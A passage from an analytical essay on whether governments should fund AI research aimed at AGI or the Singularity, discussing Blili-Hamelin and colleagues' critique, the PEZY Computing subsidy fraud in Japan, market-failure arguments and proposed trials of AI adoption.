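Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend setting more specific goals, pursuing a wider variety of goals and methods, and giving more people a say in choosing them. They would spread computing power more evenly over different approaches instead of putting most of it into AGI. History gives some support for this, because a government that had funded the most popular method in the past would have backed the wrong one. For decades researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's AI, while the industry put its money into expert systems, programs that follow rules written by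 specialists.

Whether spreading the money works depends on how much a small project can achieve. Suppose one approach has a 10% chance of a breakthrough if it gets the whole budget. If the ministry divides the budget equally among ten unrelated approaches and each has a 3% chance, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 26%. If each has only a 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one breakthrough is about 5%. Training the largest AI models probably resembles the 0.5% case, while work on new methods may often resemble the 3% case.

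The paper argues from examples and does not measure how much talk of AGI has harmed research. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that several of the traps exist without such talk. Their demand for specific goals is also not enough by itself. They cite reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which OpenAI has achieved AGI only when its systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. That goal is very specific, but they dislike it because profit is a poor measure of what benefits people.

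They concede that some proposals to keep AGI as the goal but define it better avoid some of the traps. They reject this approach mainly because people want AGI as a goal in order to unify the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and because the word now attracts hype however it is defined. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, and people who accept it would disagree about what it requires. Its advantage is that a project that helps nobody clearly fails to meet it.

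They do think that action on the climate may need a unifying goal. Climate policy has a quantity that everybody can measure, the amount of greenhouse gas in the air, but the Singularity has nothing similar.

### Subsidy fraud at PEZY Computing

A fraud case in Japan involved PEZY Computing, a designer of supercomputer chips whose president publicly promoted the Singularity. The company was founded in Tokyo in 2010. In 2015, machines with its chips took the top three places in the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by performance per watt.

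That September, WIRED Japan held its first Tokyo Singularity Summit, according to Dentsu-ho, a magazine published by the advertising company Dentsu. PEZY's president, Motoaki Saito, gave a talk called "The Impact of Pre-Singularity". According to the magazine, the audience heard that with enough funding Japan could have a machine 100 times as fast as its K computer by 2020. One speaker said that Japan invested a hundredth as much in research as the United States and was certain to lose if this continued, and he urged the audience, "Let's trigger the Singularity from Japan". Dentsu-ho credits the appeal to Saito, but the speaker went on to say that "Mr. Saito" would build the hardware, so the speaker was probably Takuya Matsuda, who had introduced Saito.

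In December 2017 prosecutors arrested Saito and a colleague, Daisuke Suzuki, on suspicion of defrauding a public funding agency, the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), of ¥431 million (The Japan Times, 2017). In July 2018 the Tokyo District Court gave Suzuki a three-year prison sentence, suspended for four years, for a fraud involving a larger sum, about ¥653 million ($5.8 million) (The Japan Times, 2018).

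The court found that Suzuki and Saito had sent NEDO a report with inflated development costs, supported by false bills and delivery slips that involved business partners and affiliates that did not exist. The judge said that Saito had given the instructions and that Suzuki had not played a leading role. Saito was still on trial, and the findings in Suzuki's case were not a verdict on him.

PEZY made working chips, which powered Gyoukou, the fourth-fastest supercomputer in the world in November 2017. The following April, Japan's marine science agency, which housed the machine, cancelled the contract. WikiChip Fuse's *Japan cancels contract, kicks out 4th fastest supercomputer amid fraud charges* reports that the agency wanted Gyoukou removed as soon as possible and the previous system put back. Japanese scientists therefore also lost a fast computer, and the ¥653 million does not include that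 loss.

The case shows that a company with real technical success and high ambitions can still keep dishonest accounts, and that NEDO paid without noticing that some of the suppliers did not exist. It is very weak evidence that the Singularity as a goal leads to fraud. NEDO paid the money for supercomputer development in March and April 2014, about a year and a half before the summit. Connecting the goal with fraud would require comparing the rate of fraud in projects like PEZY's with the rate in other subsidised projects. A single case cannot show whether the rate is closer to one grant in 20, which would be alarming, or one in 2,000, which would not.

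The authorities' response also suggests that Japan had not made the Singularity its guiding goal. They arrested the president of a leading supercomputer company and gave up one of the fastest machines in the world. A government that believed the machine would decide the country's future would have been tempted not to act.

Better checks can deal with invented suppliers. Under current rules (NEDO, 2024), a company that overcharges may have to return the money and may lose access to new subsidies and contracts for up to three years, and other ministries may also exclude it. These penalties should deter a company that lives on grants more than one whose managers expect a single breakthrough to make them rich.

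Wasteful spending on genuine research is harder to detect than fraud. An inspector can check whether a supplier exists, but could not determine whether ¥653 million of research had brought the Singularity any closer. A programme could therefore follow the rules, spend many times that sum and achieve nothing.

### The case for paying for the frontier

Defenders of frontier research can point out that firms cannot adopt what nobody has invented, so a country that spent everything on adoption would rely on others to keep inventing. Dentsu-ho traces the internet, GPS, the voice technology in Siri and self-driving cars to research in which governments worked with universities and industry, for example through the American defence research agency DARPA. This public research later spread, but its funders could describe what they wanted in fairly concrete terms, such as a receiver that can determine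 its own position. The examples therefore support public research in general more than they support the Singularity as its aim.

Markets also underfund research when companies cannot keep enough of the benefit. If a discovery costs $10 million and is worth $50 million to the public, but a company could earn only $6 million from it, no company will pay for it and the government should. Safety research often fits this description, because a company that learns how to control an AI system protects everybody, including its competitors. Basic science often fits too, but a larger model that a company can sell next year fits much less well. On this argument, a state that wanted a good Singularity would spend most of its money on work that companies neglect and little on work they are already racing to do.

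A more radical reply is that AI will not spread as electricity did. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first. But it argues that this does not make AI continuous with past technologies and therefore normal, as Narayanan and Kapoor conclude. The growth equation also predicts a slow start before an explosion. The post agrees with some of their policy advice, but for the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is abnormal, the West must keep control of where the technology goes and must not slow its defences while its enemies improve their weapons.

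Suppose AI automated research and, within a year, doubled the advanced system's gain in the earlier example from 10% to 20%. Even if that system still reached only a fifth of the economy, it would add 4% to output, more than the 3% from wide adoption. AI might also speed up its own adoption. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to get the most from electric motors, whereas a capable AI agent could learn a firm's software and train its staff. AI would help less with other delays, such as waiting for a regulator to approve a medical device or a town to agree to a new power line.

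### Evidence that could settle the question

Researchers could test some of this fairly cheaply. A ministry could pick 2,000 small firms at random and give half of them the newest AI system. The other half would get an older system and enough staff training to make the cost equal. If the firms with training produced more after two years, public money would be better spent on adoption, at least for firms of that kind. The ministry could repeat the trial with later systems. If firms given the newest system began to produce more even without the training, that would suggest past patterns of diffusion no longer applied.

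It would also help to track how long firms take to make good use of new AI abilities. If that delay fell from eight years for one generation of AI to eight months for the next, Ding's history would become a poor guide. The case for adoption would grow stronger if the delay stayed the same while laboratories kept reporting better models.

Governments could check whether their grants to AI companies make any difference by comparing companies that narrowly won a grant with companies that narrowly missed out. If those that missed out built the same data centres on the same schedule, the grants were wasted.

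Countries without leading AI companies lose little by letting others pay for the research if their firms can buy the best systems at about the same price as firms in the inventing country, and only a few months later. If companies or governments start withholding the best systems from other countries, being first becomes worth more. Supporting Ding's argument would then require an example of a country that prospered with a general-purpose technology it could neither invent nor buy.
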